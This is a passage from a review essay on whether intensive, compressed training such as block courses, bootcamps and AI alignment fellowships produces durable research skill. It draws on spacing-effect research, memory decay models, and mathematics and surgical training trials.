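# Does Intensive, Compressed Training Produce Lasting Research Skill in Technical Fields?

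## What intensive training is, and what counts as durable research skill

Intensive training packs a large amount of teaching and practice into a short period. Universities compress semester courses into four or six weeks, coding bootcamps prepare career changers for software jobs in a few months, and research fields have workshops, summer schools and short fellowships for people who want to start doing research soon. ARENA and MATS are examples in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. All these programmes depend on the assumption that people who learn a skill quickly will still have it months or years later, and can use it on problems they weren't given during the course.

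### What "intensive" means

Universities have a fairly settled definition of an *intensive course*. Scott (2003), in *Attributes of High-Quality Intensive Courses*, described it as a semester- or quarter-equivalent class in a compressed, accelerated or condensed format, so the same content is taught in fewer weeks. Other terms describe much the same idea. *Higher Ed in Half the Time*, a review of work from 2010 to 2024, adds "abbreviated", and Australian universities mostly use "block teaching".

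Universities use "block" and "intensive" for very different formats. *Building a Picture of the Block Model* (Thomas, Muscat and Marland, 2025) reviews 138 sources on intensive university teaching. "Block" usually meant taking one unit at a time for four to six weeks. But Southern Cross University in Australia runs six-week terms in which students may take two units at once. Some courses open an ordinary semester with a five-day block, and others meet at weekends. "Intensive" on its own covered both one-week courses and courses of five to eight weeks.

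The term "intensive" covers three different changes to a timetable. A course can take fewer calendar weeks, fill more hours of each day, or be the only subject the student is studying. These changes often occur together, as at Quest University, where students had three hours of class a day, five days a week, over 24 days, plus five hours of independent study daily. They can also occur separately. Weekend teaching makes for long days without limiting students to a single subject, and a five-day block at the start of a semester does not shorten the semester. The three changes probably affect learning differently. Long days tire people, studying a single subject removes competition for attention, and fewer weeks leave less time between practice sessions. A study that compares "intensive" with "normal" teaching usually cannot separate these effects.

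US federal regulations (published online as the eCFR) define a credit hour as roughly one hour of class and two hours of other work a week for about fifteen weeks, "or the equivalent amount of work over a different period of time". A three-credit course therefore totals about 135 hours, however many weeks it lasts.

Compressing a course shortens the gaps between practice sessions, even when the total hours stay the same. Suppose a 120-hour statistics course covers ten topics, each in three four-hour sessions. The fast version runs eight hours a day, five days a week, for three weeks. The slow version holds one session every Monday and Thursday for fifteen weeks, with the same exercises and teacher. In the fast version, students practise the first topic on Monday morning, Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, so a lunch break and a night separate the sessions. In the slow version, the sessions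 are three and four days apart.

The *gap* is the time between two practice sessions on the same material. *Massed practice* packs the sessions on a topic together, with little or no gap, while *spaced practice* spreads the same amount of practice over sessions days or weeks apart. People usually retain what they learn better with spaced practice, which is the main theoretical worry about compressed courses. A compressed course can still include some spacing. The teacher of the three-week course could return to the first topic every Monday, creating gaps of a week, but could not create a gap of a month.

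Now suppose both groups sit the same exam on the Monday after their last session. Students in the fast course last practised the first topic 20 days ago, and students in the slow course 14 weeks ago. The time between the last practice session and the test is called the *retention interval*. If the two groups tie, the fast course may still have taught the early topics less well, because its students had less time to forget them.

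Bootcamps and workshops need separate treatment because most have no full-length version to compare with. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *short-format training* for instruction that lasts hours, days or a few weeks, and stresses that it differs from a shortened degree course. Organisers often cannot predict what learners already know, instructors tend to be subject experts with little training in teaching, and two courses on a similar topic may differ widely. Applying evidence about compressed university terms to a five-week research bootcamp therefore requires some care.

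### The parts of research skill

"Research skill" also covers several things. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers when the user first states an opinion. She needs facts and concepts, such as what fine-tuning does to a model, and coding and tool use, to send the model ten thousand questions and store the replies. She needs experimental procedure to run the test properly, with a control condition that leaves out the stated opinion, enough samples, and a log of what she ran. She then has to write up the result without claiming more than the evidence supports. Before and during all this, she needs *research judgement*, the skill of choosing questions, designing experiments and reading results. She uses it to decide whether the question is worth a month of work and whether a positive result would mean what she hopes it means.

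Researchers often call this last part "research taste", and it is now being measured because AI developers want to know whether their models have it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from coding by having the person or model under test decide which experiments to run, while a fixed coding agent implements them and reports back. It scores taste as efficiency, so someone who reaches the same result with half the computing time spent on experiments scores twice as high. The score covers only the experimental part of taste, because the research problem is given. *rTaste* (2026), another test of AI research agents, helps distinguish judgement from procedure. An agent that proposes experiments with predictable outcomes uses its budget poorly even if it runs every one of them correctly.

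The parts of research skill differ in how quickly a learner finds out about mistakes. Code that fails does so within minutes. Drawing on experience of mentoring people who study the inner workings of neural networks, Nanda (2025) writes in *My research process* that a well-designed experiment can give an answer in hours or days, while feedback on whether a research idea was good can take months. Nanda compares the learner to a neural network with too little training data. This is one practitioner's account, not a study, but the reasoning is hard to dispute, since a trainee on a ten-week programme might see the results of dozens of experiments but the outcome of only one project. Nanda also counts good writing as part of taste, but it seems better to treat writing separately because a mentor can mark a draft in a day.

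Judgement is slow to learn and hard to test. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals and discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. Even after the team kept only the strong-confidence labels, estimated agreement was only 77 percent, where chance would give 50. A trainee's judgement a year after a course is therefore harder to mark than a coding test, because there is no clean answer key.

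### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, which instructors can observe during training and on the last day, from *learning*. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer. Soderstrom and Bjork want instruction to produce skills that are durable, meaning that people can still access them after a period of disuse, and flexible, meaning that people can use them outside the conditions of the course. A durable research skill in the full sense has both properties.

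Performance during training can overstate or understate lasting learning. Soderstrom and Bjork recount an experiment for the British postal service in which Baddeley and Longman (1978) taught postal workers to type new postcodes. Workers who practised for several hours a day reached any given speed in fewer days, but those who practised less each day, over more days, kept the skill better. The opposite happened in a ladder-climbing study by Stelmach (1969), where a group with little rest between attempts climbed fewer rungs during training than a well-rested group, then caught up on a later test once the tiredness had gone. Tiredness could likewise cause an exam at the end of an exhausting bootcamp to understate what people have learned. With massed practice, though, performance during training more often overstates learning.

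One explanation, by Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork (1992), is that a memory has two strengths. *Retrieval strength* is how easily a person can currently recall it, and *storage strength* is how firmly it is connected to everything else the person knows. A test on the last day measures retrieval strength, which is high for anything the student did that morning. Storage strength can't be seen directly, but it slows the loss of retrieval strength and speeds up relearning. On this theory, *skill decay*, the loss of a trained skill over a period without use, is mostly a loss of retrieval strength.

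Students' own ratings of training have the same problem, and students' misjudgments about learning make it worse. In the postal study, workers on the spaced timetable were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind, which was true during training. When McCabe (2011) asked undergraduates to choose between massed and spaced study, 93 percent picked massed study as the more effective. Koriat and colleagues (2004) asked separate groups to predict how many word pairs they would recall immediately, after a day or after a week. The predictions were about the same for all three delays, but actual recall fell steeply. People also misjudge *retrieval practice*, which is learning by recalling or reproducing something from memory instead of rereading it. In Roediger and Karpicke (2006), participants expected repeated reading to help them remember a passage best a week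 later. Repeated reading gave the best recall after five minutes, but participants who had practised recall remembered more after a week.

A satisfaction survey can reveal a bad teacher or an unworkable timetable. But a trainee who says on the last day that she can now design experiments is mostly reporting how easy the work felt that week.

A better check tests the skill after a delay. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which deals with physiotherapy and medical training, distinguishes a test straight after practice from a retention test, which follows a rest, and a transfer test, which uses a changed situation. The rest in such studies is usually a few hours or days, which is long enough for fatigue and short-lived fluency to wear off but much too short to show what a programme's graduates can do the following year.

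*Transfer* means applying what someone learned in training to a different task or setting. A student who learned to spot a missing control group in drug trials and then spots one in a machine learning paper has transferred the skill. Psychologists call it near transfer when the new task resembles the old one and far transfer when it doesn't, though they draw the line in different places. Transfer often fails. *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* calls this the "inert knowledge" problem, in which people have knowledge but cannot apply it in a new situation. This problem matters for research training because a research problem is by definition not one from the course.

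### From practice to later use

These distinctions form a sequence. Practice leads to performance at the end of the course, some of that performance is retained, some of what is retained transfers to new tasks, and the person then does or doesn't use it in later work. The sequence can stop at any step. A trainee may pass the final project in June and be unable to write the same code in December. Another may still be able to write it but not recognize that a new problem calls for it. A third may be able to do both but have taken a job that never requires the skill, which no course schedule could have prevented.

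Corporate trainers use a similar scale, Kirkpatrick's four-level model. *The Learning Transfer of Dementia Training Program Participants* summarises the levels as reaction (whether people liked the training), learning, changed behaviour and results. The model has no separate level for forgetting, which is a serious omission when the question is whether skills from a few weeks of training will last.

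To compare findings along the chain, researchers mostly use the *effect size* *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

If a trained group averages 70 points on a test, an untrained group averages 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. This number means little unless we know when the test was given and what was compared. *Building capacity for HIV and implementation science among students* reports on a research boot camp whose students rose from 2.56 to 4.13 on a competency score in one subject, with a *d* of 0.99. By the formula above, using the average standard deviation of the two sets of scores, *d* should be about 1.9. The paper also reports a larger *d* for leadership than for that subject, although leadership scores rose by only 0.45 points, which was not statistically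 significant. The printed values look like standard deviations of the changes, not effect sizes. Even the corrected figure only compares students' scores at the end of the boot camp with their own earlier scores, so it is compatible with almost any result a year later.

A *selection effect* is a difference in outcomes caused by who enrolled or gained admission rather than by the training. If a fellowship admits one applicant in twenty and its fellows later publish, many of them might have published anyway. Less selective programmes can have this problem too. IGHE, a higher-education institute at Duke Kunshan University, points out that many block and intensive courses attract a different student body from ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues add that some learners benefit from instruction even when the teaching is bad, so a course full of such learners will look effective however well or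 badly it is taught.

Most studies measure a single stage, usually the end of the course. Thomas and colleagues found mainly case studies and short-term evaluations, often with different lecturers and students in the two formats, and they call for long-term studies of how much content students remember. Of their 138 sources, 62 percent reported improved student outcomes. Those outcomes include grades, satisfaction and "retention", which in this literature means staying enrolled rather than remembering the material.

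A study's verdict can depend on which link it measures. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* (2026) compares a one-year accelerated research programme with a two-year one. The two-year trainees had higher ratings of research skill and more publications and presentations, but the groups did not differ significantly in final grades, awards or entry to graduate school. The shorter programme would therefore look just as good if judged by graduate school entry, but not if judged by publications. However, the two-year trainees had twice as long to produce papers, so the publication count partly reflects time in the programme and cannot by itself show which group had become better researchers.

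## How gaps between practice sessions affect memory

Psychologists have studied the timing of practice since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus published his experiments on memory. Their main finding is the *spacing effect*: people remember material better when they spread their practice out than when they do it all at once. How long the gaps in a compressed course need to be depends on when people will need the material.

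A typical experiment has three sessions. People first learn some material, such as foreign words. After a gap they practise it again, and after a retention interval they take a test. The experimenter gives different groups different gaps and tries to keep everything else the same, including the amount of practice. The amount of practice can easily end up unequal, for example if everyone practises in the second session until they make no mistakes. People with a long gap have forgotten more, so they get more practice.

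### Short gaps, long gaps and the date of the test

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviews 839 assessments of spaced practice from 317 experiments on recall of verbal material such as word lists, word pairs and facts. Where experimenters compared massed with spaced practice, people recalled an average of 37 percent of the material after massed practice and 47 percent after spaced practice. Massed practice did as well or better in only 12 of 271 comparisons.

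Spacing helped even when the test came within a minute (50 percent against 41 for massed practice). This seems inconsistent with cramming working for an exam the next morning, but the review defined massed practice very strictly. An item counted as massed only if it stayed in view with no break of a second or more. Reading a list of 20 words twice in a row counted as spaced practice, because other words came between the two sightings of each one. Almost all practice in a bootcamp would also count as spaced under this definition.

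Comparing short gaps with long ones is more useful for a course, and the result depends on how long after the last session people are tested. On tests within two hours, people with gaps of a minute to three hours recalled 54 percent, and people with gaps of two to 28 days recalled 36 percent. On tests a month or more later, people with the same short gaps recalled 27 percent, and people with gaps of one to six months recalled 50 percent. However, these averages come from different studies with different material, and the difference on the later tests was based on 14 data points and was not statistically significant.

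Experiments that vary the gap while keeping the material the same are more convincing. *Optimizing Distributed Practice* (Cepeda, Coburn and colleagues, 2009) reports two laboratory studies with foreign vocabulary, obscure facts and the names of unfamiliar objects. Bahrick and colleagues (1993) followed four people learning foreign vocabulary over several years. The table gives the percentage of items people recalled.

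| Material | Test after | 1-day gap | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days | 56 days | 84 days | 168 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (2009) | 10 days | 74 | 69 | 65 | – | – | – | – |
| Facts (2009) | 168 days | 33 | 47 | – | 56 | – | 43 | 45 |
| Object names (2009) | 168 days | 9 | 14 | – | 26 | – | 19 | 17 |
| Vocabulary (1993) | 1 year | – | – | 62 | 67 | 76 | – | – |
| Vocabulary (1993) | 5 years | – | – | 36 | 46 | 60 | – | – |

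For a test ten days later, the one-day gap did best. For a test six months later it did worst, and people who reviewed after 28 days recalled far more. Waiting longer than 28 days cost something, but even people who waited six months for their review beat those who waited a day. (The 2009 figures come from a manuscript that the 2006 review drew on. The published abstract puts the largest gain from the best gap at 150 percent, somewhat less than the near-tripling for object names here.)

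In the 1993 study, the longest gap between sessions led to the best recall at every delay, and by a wide margin after five years. However, learners practised to a perfect score in every session, so those with longer gaps also practised more. The extra practice probably explains some of the difference between 36 and 60 percent.

### The best gap for a given delay

Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, studied how the best gap between practice sessions changes with the delay before the final test. They tested 1,354 people from an online panel on 32 trivia facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). Everyone practised until they had answered each question correctly once. After a gap of between three minutes and 105 days, they all went through the whole list twice more, seeing the right answer each time, so a longer gap did not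 bring extra practice. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the second session.

At every delay, recall rose steeply as the gap lengthened, peaked, and then fell slowly. The team fitted a smooth curve to the scores to estimate where each peak was.

| Test after | Best gap for recall | Best gap as a share of the delay | Gain in recall over a 3-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
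| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The gains are for the best gap tested at each of the four delays, which was 1, 11, 21 and 21 days respectively. They are relative, so a 111 percent gain means that people recalled a little over twice as much.

The best gap grows with the delay, but more slowly. From the top row to the bottom, the delay grows fiftyfold and the best gap only ninefold, so no fixed percentage of the delay works as a rule. The best gap is 43 percent of a one-week delay, or about 3 days, and 8 percent of a one-year delay, or about 29 days. On a multiple-choice test, the shares were 24 and 7 percent, or about 2 days and 26 days. Cepeda and colleagues round these figures to 20 to 40 percent of a one-week delay and 5 to 10 percent of a one-year delay, or roughly 1.5 to 3 days and 18 to 37 days.

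These estimates are approximate. At the one-week delay, the group with a one-day gap scored highest, and the peak at three days appears only on the fitted curve, because no group had a gap between two and seven days. Each group with the 350-day delay had 25 to 45 people, and the top-scoring group was the smallest. It seems safest to say that the best gap is one to three days for a test in a week, and three to five weeks for a test in a year.

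The exact gap matters little as long as it isn't too short, because recall rises steeply as the gap approaches the best length and falls gently beyond it. Someone who is unsure should therefore choose the longer gap. To remember something for several years, Cepeda and colleagues suggest reviewing it after at least several months. That goes beyond their data, which stop at 350 days, though it fits the 1993 study. They also warn against confining a topic to a single week of a course. A three-week course is too short for even the four-week gap that suits a test a year later.

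### Why gaps help

The simplest explanation of the spacing effect is inattention. When something is repeated after a few seconds, it feels familiar, so people pay less attention to it. This may well happen within a single sitting, but it doesn't explain the results over weeks and months. Cepeda and colleagues argued in 2006 that if attention only makes a memory stronger, without changing how fast it fades, the gap that produces the strongest memory should be best for every test date. But the best gap changes with the test date. Hintzman and colleagues had also found, in 1975, that rewarding people for remembering doesn't shrink the spacing effect.

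Another explanation is that the later session makes people retrieve the earlier one. Someone who meets a word again after a week has to recall seeing it before, and the effort strengthens the memory. After five seconds there is nothing to retrieve, because the word is still in mind. After five years they may be unable to recall the earlier session, in which case the review is just a first lesson. So this account correctly predicts that the best gap is somewhere in between. Thios and D'Agostino (1976) found that longer gaps helped when the task required people to retrieve the first presentation and made no difference when it didn't. The account explains less clearly why the best gap should grow with the delay before the test.

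According to context theories, people store some of their surroundings and state of mind along with a fact, and recall the fact more easily when their current situation resembles the stored one. Because context drifts over time, people store two different contexts when sessions are a month apart, but nearly the same one twice when both sessions fall on the same morning. With two different contexts stored, a later test is more likely to resemble at least one of them. A simulation of a simple version of this theory in the 2006 review produced the right pattern, including a best gap that grows with the delay before the test but shrinks as a share of that delay.

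*Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models* (Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues, 2009) describes a fuller version in which some parts of the context drift within minutes and others over months. This model accurately predicted the best gaps in four experiments, including the large online one, using only how fast people forget the material after a single session. This is strong evidence for the model because it was not tuned to any results about gaps.

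But context theories don't explain some other findings. Ross and Landauer (1978) found that studying two different words far apart did not raise the chance of later recalling at least one of them, though it should have if variety of context were all that mattered. Making people study an item in varied ways also often fails to improve recall.

### A decay model, with numbers

The remaining explanation concerns how fast new memories fade. Pavlik and Anderson (2003), in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, proposed that each practice leaves its own trace, and that the trace's rate of decay depends on how active the memory already is at that moment. If the item is still fresh, the new trace fades fast. If the old traces have weakened, the new one fades slowly. (ACT-R is a computer model of human thinking, and this proposal changes its memory component.) Pavlik and Anderson developed the model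 further in 2005, and the core equations, without later additions for differences between people and items, are:

$$m_n = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d_k}\right) \qquad d_k = c\,e^{m_{k-1}} + a$$

Here $m_n$ is the activation of an item after $n$ practices, $t_k$ is the time in seconds since practice number $k$, and $d_k$ is the decay rate of the trace from that practice. The constant $a$ is the slowest possible rate of decay, and $c$ sets how much existing activation speeds it up. A third equation turns activation into the probability of recall:

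$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\tau - m)/s}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the activation at which people recall an item half the time, and $s$ is the amount of random noise.

Pavlik and Anderson (2003) estimated $a = 0.167$, $c = 0.232$, $\tau = -0.669$ and $s = 0.252$. They also found that people forget more slowly between laboratory sessions than during them, so their model counts each second between sessions as 0.031 seconds.

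Suppose someone practises a word twice, either 10 seconds apart (massed) or 1,000 seconds apart, which is about 17 minutes (spaced). On both schedules the first trace decays at the slowest rate, 0.167, because there is no earlier activation to speed it up. By the time of the second practice, that trace has shrunk to $10^{-0.167} = 0.681$ on the massed schedule and $1000^{-0.167} = 0.316$ on the spaced one. The second traces therefore get different decay rates:

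$$d_2 = 0.232 \times 0.681 + 0.167 = 0.325 \quad \text{(massed)}$$

$$d_2 = 0.232 \times 0.316 + 0.167 = 0.240 \quad \text{(spaced)}$$

Now test the person one minute after the second practice. On the massed schedule the traces are 70 and 60 seconds old, so they add up to $70^{-0.167} + 60^{-0.325} = 0.756$. On the spaced schedule they are 1,060 and 60 seconds old and add up to 0.686. For a test seven days later, the 604,800 seconds count as about 18,700. Putting each sum through the logarithm and the recall equation gives these results:

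| Schedule | Test after | First trace | Second trace | Probability of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massed | 1 minute | 0.492 | 0.264 | 82% |
| Spaced | 1 minute | 0.312 | 0.374 | 76% |
| Massed | 7 days | 0.193 | 0.041 | 4% |
| Spaced | 7 days | 0.192 | 0.094 | 9% |

One minute after the second practice, massed practice is ahead because its first trace is only 70 seconds old, while the first trace on the spaced schedule is almost 18 minutes old. A week later, the first traces are almost equally strong (0.193 for massed practice and 0.192 for spaced), and spacing is ahead because its second trace is more than twice as strong. With these constants, the two schedules tie about three and a half minutes after the second practice, and spacing is ahead from then on.

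In Pavlik and Anderson's experiment, forty people learned Japanese words and their English translations, practising each pair up to eight times at intervals of 2, 14 or 98 trials. Wider spacing lowered their scores during the first session but raised them when they returned a day or a week later. This later benefit was larger for words they had practised more often.

The model's typical error on these scores was 4.6 percentage points, which is good. But to fit an older experiment on recognising letter strings, Pavlik and Anderson had to change $a$ to 0.104, $c$ to 0.374 and $s$ to 0.4, so the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for other material. More seriously, when Cepeda and colleagues tried to fit the model to their 2008 data, they could not get it to produce a best gap that grows with the delay but shrinks as a share of it. The model gives a clear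 account of why massed practice is better at first and worse later, but it may be wrong about timing over months.

Retrieval, context and decay could all contribute. The choice between them makes little practical difference for a single review, but matters more when scheduling several. Lindsey and colleagues ran over 200,000 simulations each of the decay and context models, with three practice sessions per simulation. The best schedule in the decay model was almost always a long gap followed by a shorter one. Equal or growing gaps were mostly best in the context model, and growing gaps became more common as the delay before the test increased.

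Some flashcard software uses growing gaps, but little evidence shows that they work better than equal ones. The 2006 review found 22 comparisons, in which people recalled an average of 62 percent with growing gaps and 59 percent with equal gaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only three researchers had used gaps and delays before testing of at least a day. One found growing gaps better, another found equal gaps better, and the third found no difference.

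### Spacing in classrooms

Most of these experiments used isolated words or trivia, and few lasted long. In the 2006 review, 80 percent of the comparisons between gaps tested memory on the same day, and only 4 percent tested it a month or more later. Classroom studies are closer to a training programme.

*The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) combined 31 effect sizes from 22 reports, covering more than 3,000 students in schools and universities. All the studies used curriculum material, had gaps of at least a day between spaced sessions, and gave the spaced and massed practice groups equal study time. Spaced practice beat massed practice by *d* = 0.54 (95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). If scores follow a bell curve, an average student with spaced practice would outscore about 70 percent of students with massed practice.

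Mawson and Kang excluded several studies in which teachers had spread lessons over more days but no student encountered the same word twice. A longer course likewise doesn't create spaced practice unless students return to earlier material. A fifteen-week course that covers each topic once has little more spacing than a three-week course that does the same.

The studies behind the 0.54 average also had very different results. About 92 percent of the variation between studies reflected real differences between them rather than sampling error. Estimates by subject ranged from −0.11 for reading to 1.80 for teacher education, although the differences between subjects were not statistically significant. One study reported an effect of 3.11. Small studies tended to report larger effects. Mawson and Kang think this is more likely due to the small studies' methods than to unpublished studies, since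 many of the published results were not significant. Either way, the true average is probably somewhat below 0.54.

Several studies also gave the spaced group an unfair advantage. In six of the reports, the time between the last practice session and the test was unclear or differed between groups, and in most of those the spaced group finished practising closer to the test. Leaving these reports out lowered the estimate only to 0.51, so this problem doesn't explain the result. A few mathematics studies mixed topics in the spaced condition only, and mixing can help by itself.

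None of the studies tested students more than 42 days after their last practice, which is their biggest limitation as evidence about retention a year later. Few took place at universities. Within those 42 days, the effect tended to be larger at longer delays, as the laboratory work would suggest, but there were too few studies to test this properly.

Mawson and Kang's search ended in June 2023, and later work is mixed. In *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings* (2025), pupils with short intervals scored about the same (44.6 percent) as pupils with long intervals (45.9 percent). In the same project, pupils who tested themselves scored 68 percent and those who reread scored 41 percent. That comparison involved only 26 pupils, and a spacing comparison of the same size would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. The spacing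 result is therefore weak evidence against spacing, though the two comparisons together suggest that what students do in a session can matter more than when the session happens.

*A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance* (2026) covers undergraduate medical students, who have to remember a great deal for years. Randomised and controlled studies showed the most consistent benefits, but the reviewers judged none of them at low risk of bias. They also found the best schedule still uncertain. The review covers spaced repetition and retrieval practice together, so it cannot give a separate figure for spacing.

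Fixed schedules may also miss some of the benefit of spacing. Lindsey and colleagues (2014) built review software into a semester-long language course at a middle school and gave a cumulative exam after the semester ended. With equal study time, reviews tailored to each student improved retention by 16.5 percent over massed study and by 10 percent over a single spaced schedule for everyone. The single schedule therefore improved retention by only about 6 percent over massed study, a much smaller gain than the trivia experiment would suggest.

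A possible reason is that the best gap differs between students and between items. *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance* (Eglington and Pavlik, 2020) criticises standard spacing advice for ignoring these differences and how long each attempt takes. Wider gaps lead to more failed attempts, which take longer. In the Japanese vocabulary experiment, every wrong answer led to another five seconds of study. The schedule that produces the most learning per attempt may therefore not produce the most per hour, which is what matters when a course has a fixed length.

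It is also uncertain how far results for facts and vocabulary apply to more complex work. In a 1996 review of 120 articles, Moss found that longer gaps helped in over 80 percent of studies of verbal learning, but in only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as mathematical calculation.

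## Problem solving, hands-on skill and transfer to new tasks

Moss's result for intellectual skills complicates the case for applying the spacing effect to research training, because researchers need facts but spend more of their time solving problems and carrying out procedures. Experiments in mathematics and surgery are closer to that kind of work than experiments with word lists.

### Mathematics

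Rohrer and Taylor (2006), in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise on the Retention of Mathematics*, taught 116 undergraduates to work out how many ways a string of letters can be ordered when some letters repeat. For example, the string abbbcc has $6!/(3! \times 2!) = 60$ orderings. Nobody in a separate group of 50 students from the same university could solve any problem of this kind, so the task was new to the students.

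All the students did ten practice problems and saw the solution after each one. The spaced group did five problems, then five more a week later. The massed group did all ten in that later session. Students then took a test of five new problems, either one week or four weeks after their last practice. The table gives the percentage of problems they solved.

| Practice | Last five practice problems | Test after 1 week | Test after 4 weeks |
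|---|---|---|---|
| Massed | 94 | 75 | 32 |
| Spaced | 85 | 70 | 64 |

The massed group performed better during practice, and a test a week later showed no reliable difference between the groups. After four weeks, the spaced group solved twice as many problems as the massed group. Spacing can therefore help even when people have to solve problems they haven't seen before, although the benefit may not show on an early test.

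Students in this experiment practiced one procedure for about ten minutes, and each reported test score is based on roughly 30 students. Other experiments' results on similar problems differ from this one's in both directions. Rohrer and Pashler (2007) found a large benefit after only one week, while Ebersbach and Barzagar Nazari (2020) found no robust effect.

In another experiment, Rohrer and Taylor gave 100 students either three or nine practice problems in a single session. Both groups solved just under 70 percent of the test problems after a week and just under 30 percent after four weeks, so the six extra problems made no difference. This result matters for bootcamps, which tend to assign many exercises on the day they teach a technique.

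The average benefit of spacing across mathematics studies is much smaller than the four-week result. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) combined 53 effect sizes from 27 studies and found an advantage for spaced practice of 0.28 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.38). That would put the average student using spaced practice ahead of about 61 percent of students using massed practice. The advantage is about half the size of the one Mawson and Kang found across school and university subjects.

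The effect was 0.43 when experimenters taught one or a few procedures in isolation and 0.24 when they changed the timing of practice within a real course, though the difference was not significant. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons why courses might show less benefit. Later topics in mathematics use earlier ones, so even students with massed practice return to old material. Students doing homework can also look at their notes instead of recalling the method. Both reasons would apply to a programming course, where people keep using basic syntax and can look up the rest.

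The benefit of spacing may also depend on how well people first learned the material. *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge* (Ruitenburg, Guldemont and colleagues, 2025) reports this for 61 primary school pupils. An earlier exploratory analysis by Barzagar Nazari and Ebersbach found that students of middling performance benefited most. This makes sense if spacing works through retrieval, since people who never understood the method can't retrieve it a week later.

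### An engineering course and the course after it

Hopkins and colleagues (2016) tested spacing in a precalculus course for engineering students and followed the students into calculus the next semester. The team picked 48 learning objectives that later courses depend on. In earlier years, students had answered three questions on each topic, all on a quiz soon after the topic came up in class. For some randomly chosen topics, the team kept one question on that quiz and moved the other two to later quizzes, as one of the researchers explained on the blog The Learning Scientists (2016). Spacing therefore needed no extra questions or class time.

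The team randomly assigned students to two groups. The control group had massed questions on every objective, and the experimental group had massed questions on half of them and spaced questions on the rest. Sumeracki summarises the results in *Spaced Retrieval Practice Benefits Long-Term Learning and Transfer*. On the precalculus final, students did better on objectives they had practised with spacing. The experimental group also did somewhat better than the control group on objectives that both had practised in a massed way, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.058).

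The gain in the precalculus course was modest. *Helping Students Remember*, a project summary published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports a gain of 3 to 5 percent, or a third to half of a letter grade, across this study and a follow-up. Effects on long-term retention were larger. The follow-up varied the number of quiz questions separately from their timing. A month after the course ended, spacing the questions had helped, but adding more had made no significant difference, much as Rohrer and Taylor had found in the laboratory.

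The calculus results are the most relevant to lasting skill. Students from the experimental group scored higher on the cumulative calculus final, months after their last precalculus quiz, and were much more likely to earn at least a C. But their lead was not significant on the first calculus exam, which covered much of the precalculus material. If spacing helped by preserving precalculus knowledge, the lead should have been clearest on that exam. Perhaps the benefit grows as calculus makes heavier use of the earlier material, or perhaps one of the two results is partly luck. The comparison also leaves out students who didn't continue to calculus. The results are still encouraging, because few studies of spacing follow students into a later course.

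### Surgery

Surgeons often learn new techniques in one-day or weekend courses, which makes surgery a good comparison for bootcamps. Moulton, Dubrowski and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Surgical Skills*, taught 38 surgical residents to join the cut ends of tiny blood vessels under a microscope. Half had four sessions in one day, and the other half had the same sessions once a week for four weeks. Both groups had 330 minutes of training, including 155 minutes of hands-on practice, and moved from plastic tubing to arteries from turkey thighs.

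At the end of training, the groups did not differ significantly on any measure. A month later, both groups repeated a stitching drill from the course. The residents who had trained weekly were faster, used fewer hand movements and got higher overall ratings from experts who didn't know which group each resident was in. The weekly group did no better on a detailed checklist or in ratings of the finished stitches.

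Moulton and colleagues then had each resident join the cut aorta of a live, anaesthetised rat. This tested transfer, because the vessel pulsed, bled and tore in ways that tubing and turkey arteries do not. The weekly group did better on all the expert ratings. Three of the nineteen residents who had trained in one day tore the vessel beyond repair, and none of the weekly group did, though with so few people this could be chance (p = 0.07). The groups did not differ significantly in speed, or in the rats' bleeding or blood flow after the repair.

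*Randomized controlled trial comparing the effectiveness of mass and spaced learning* (Teo, Dong and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in Singapore, where medical students learned microscopic stitching in one eight-hour session or four weekly two-hour sessions. A computer scored the stitches out of 35, which removes any bias from human raters. A month after training, the spaced group averaged 31.6 and the massed group 27.6, a *d* of about 0.7. The massed group had averaged 27.5 on its first scored attempt, so it showed almost no improvement a month later.

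However, Teo and colleagues excluded three of the 18 students in the spaced group because they missed sessions, and nobody in the massed group could miss a session in the same way. If those three were less committed or less able, excluding them made the spaced group's results look better than they should have. The missed sessions also suggest a practical drawback of spacing, since it gives people more chances to drop out.

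These trials are small, as are the others in the field. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (2025), a review, describes several studies in which spaced practice improved retention, but each group had only 9 to 24 people. The review found no agreement on the best gap between sessions. In one study, four weekly sessions worked as well as four monthly ones.

### Task complexity

Joining blood vessels is difficult, but surgeons know what the result should look like, whereas researchers often don't. The best-known evidence that spacing helps less with complicated tasks comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999), which combined 112 effect sizes from 63 studies and found an overall effect size of 0.46 in favor of spacing.

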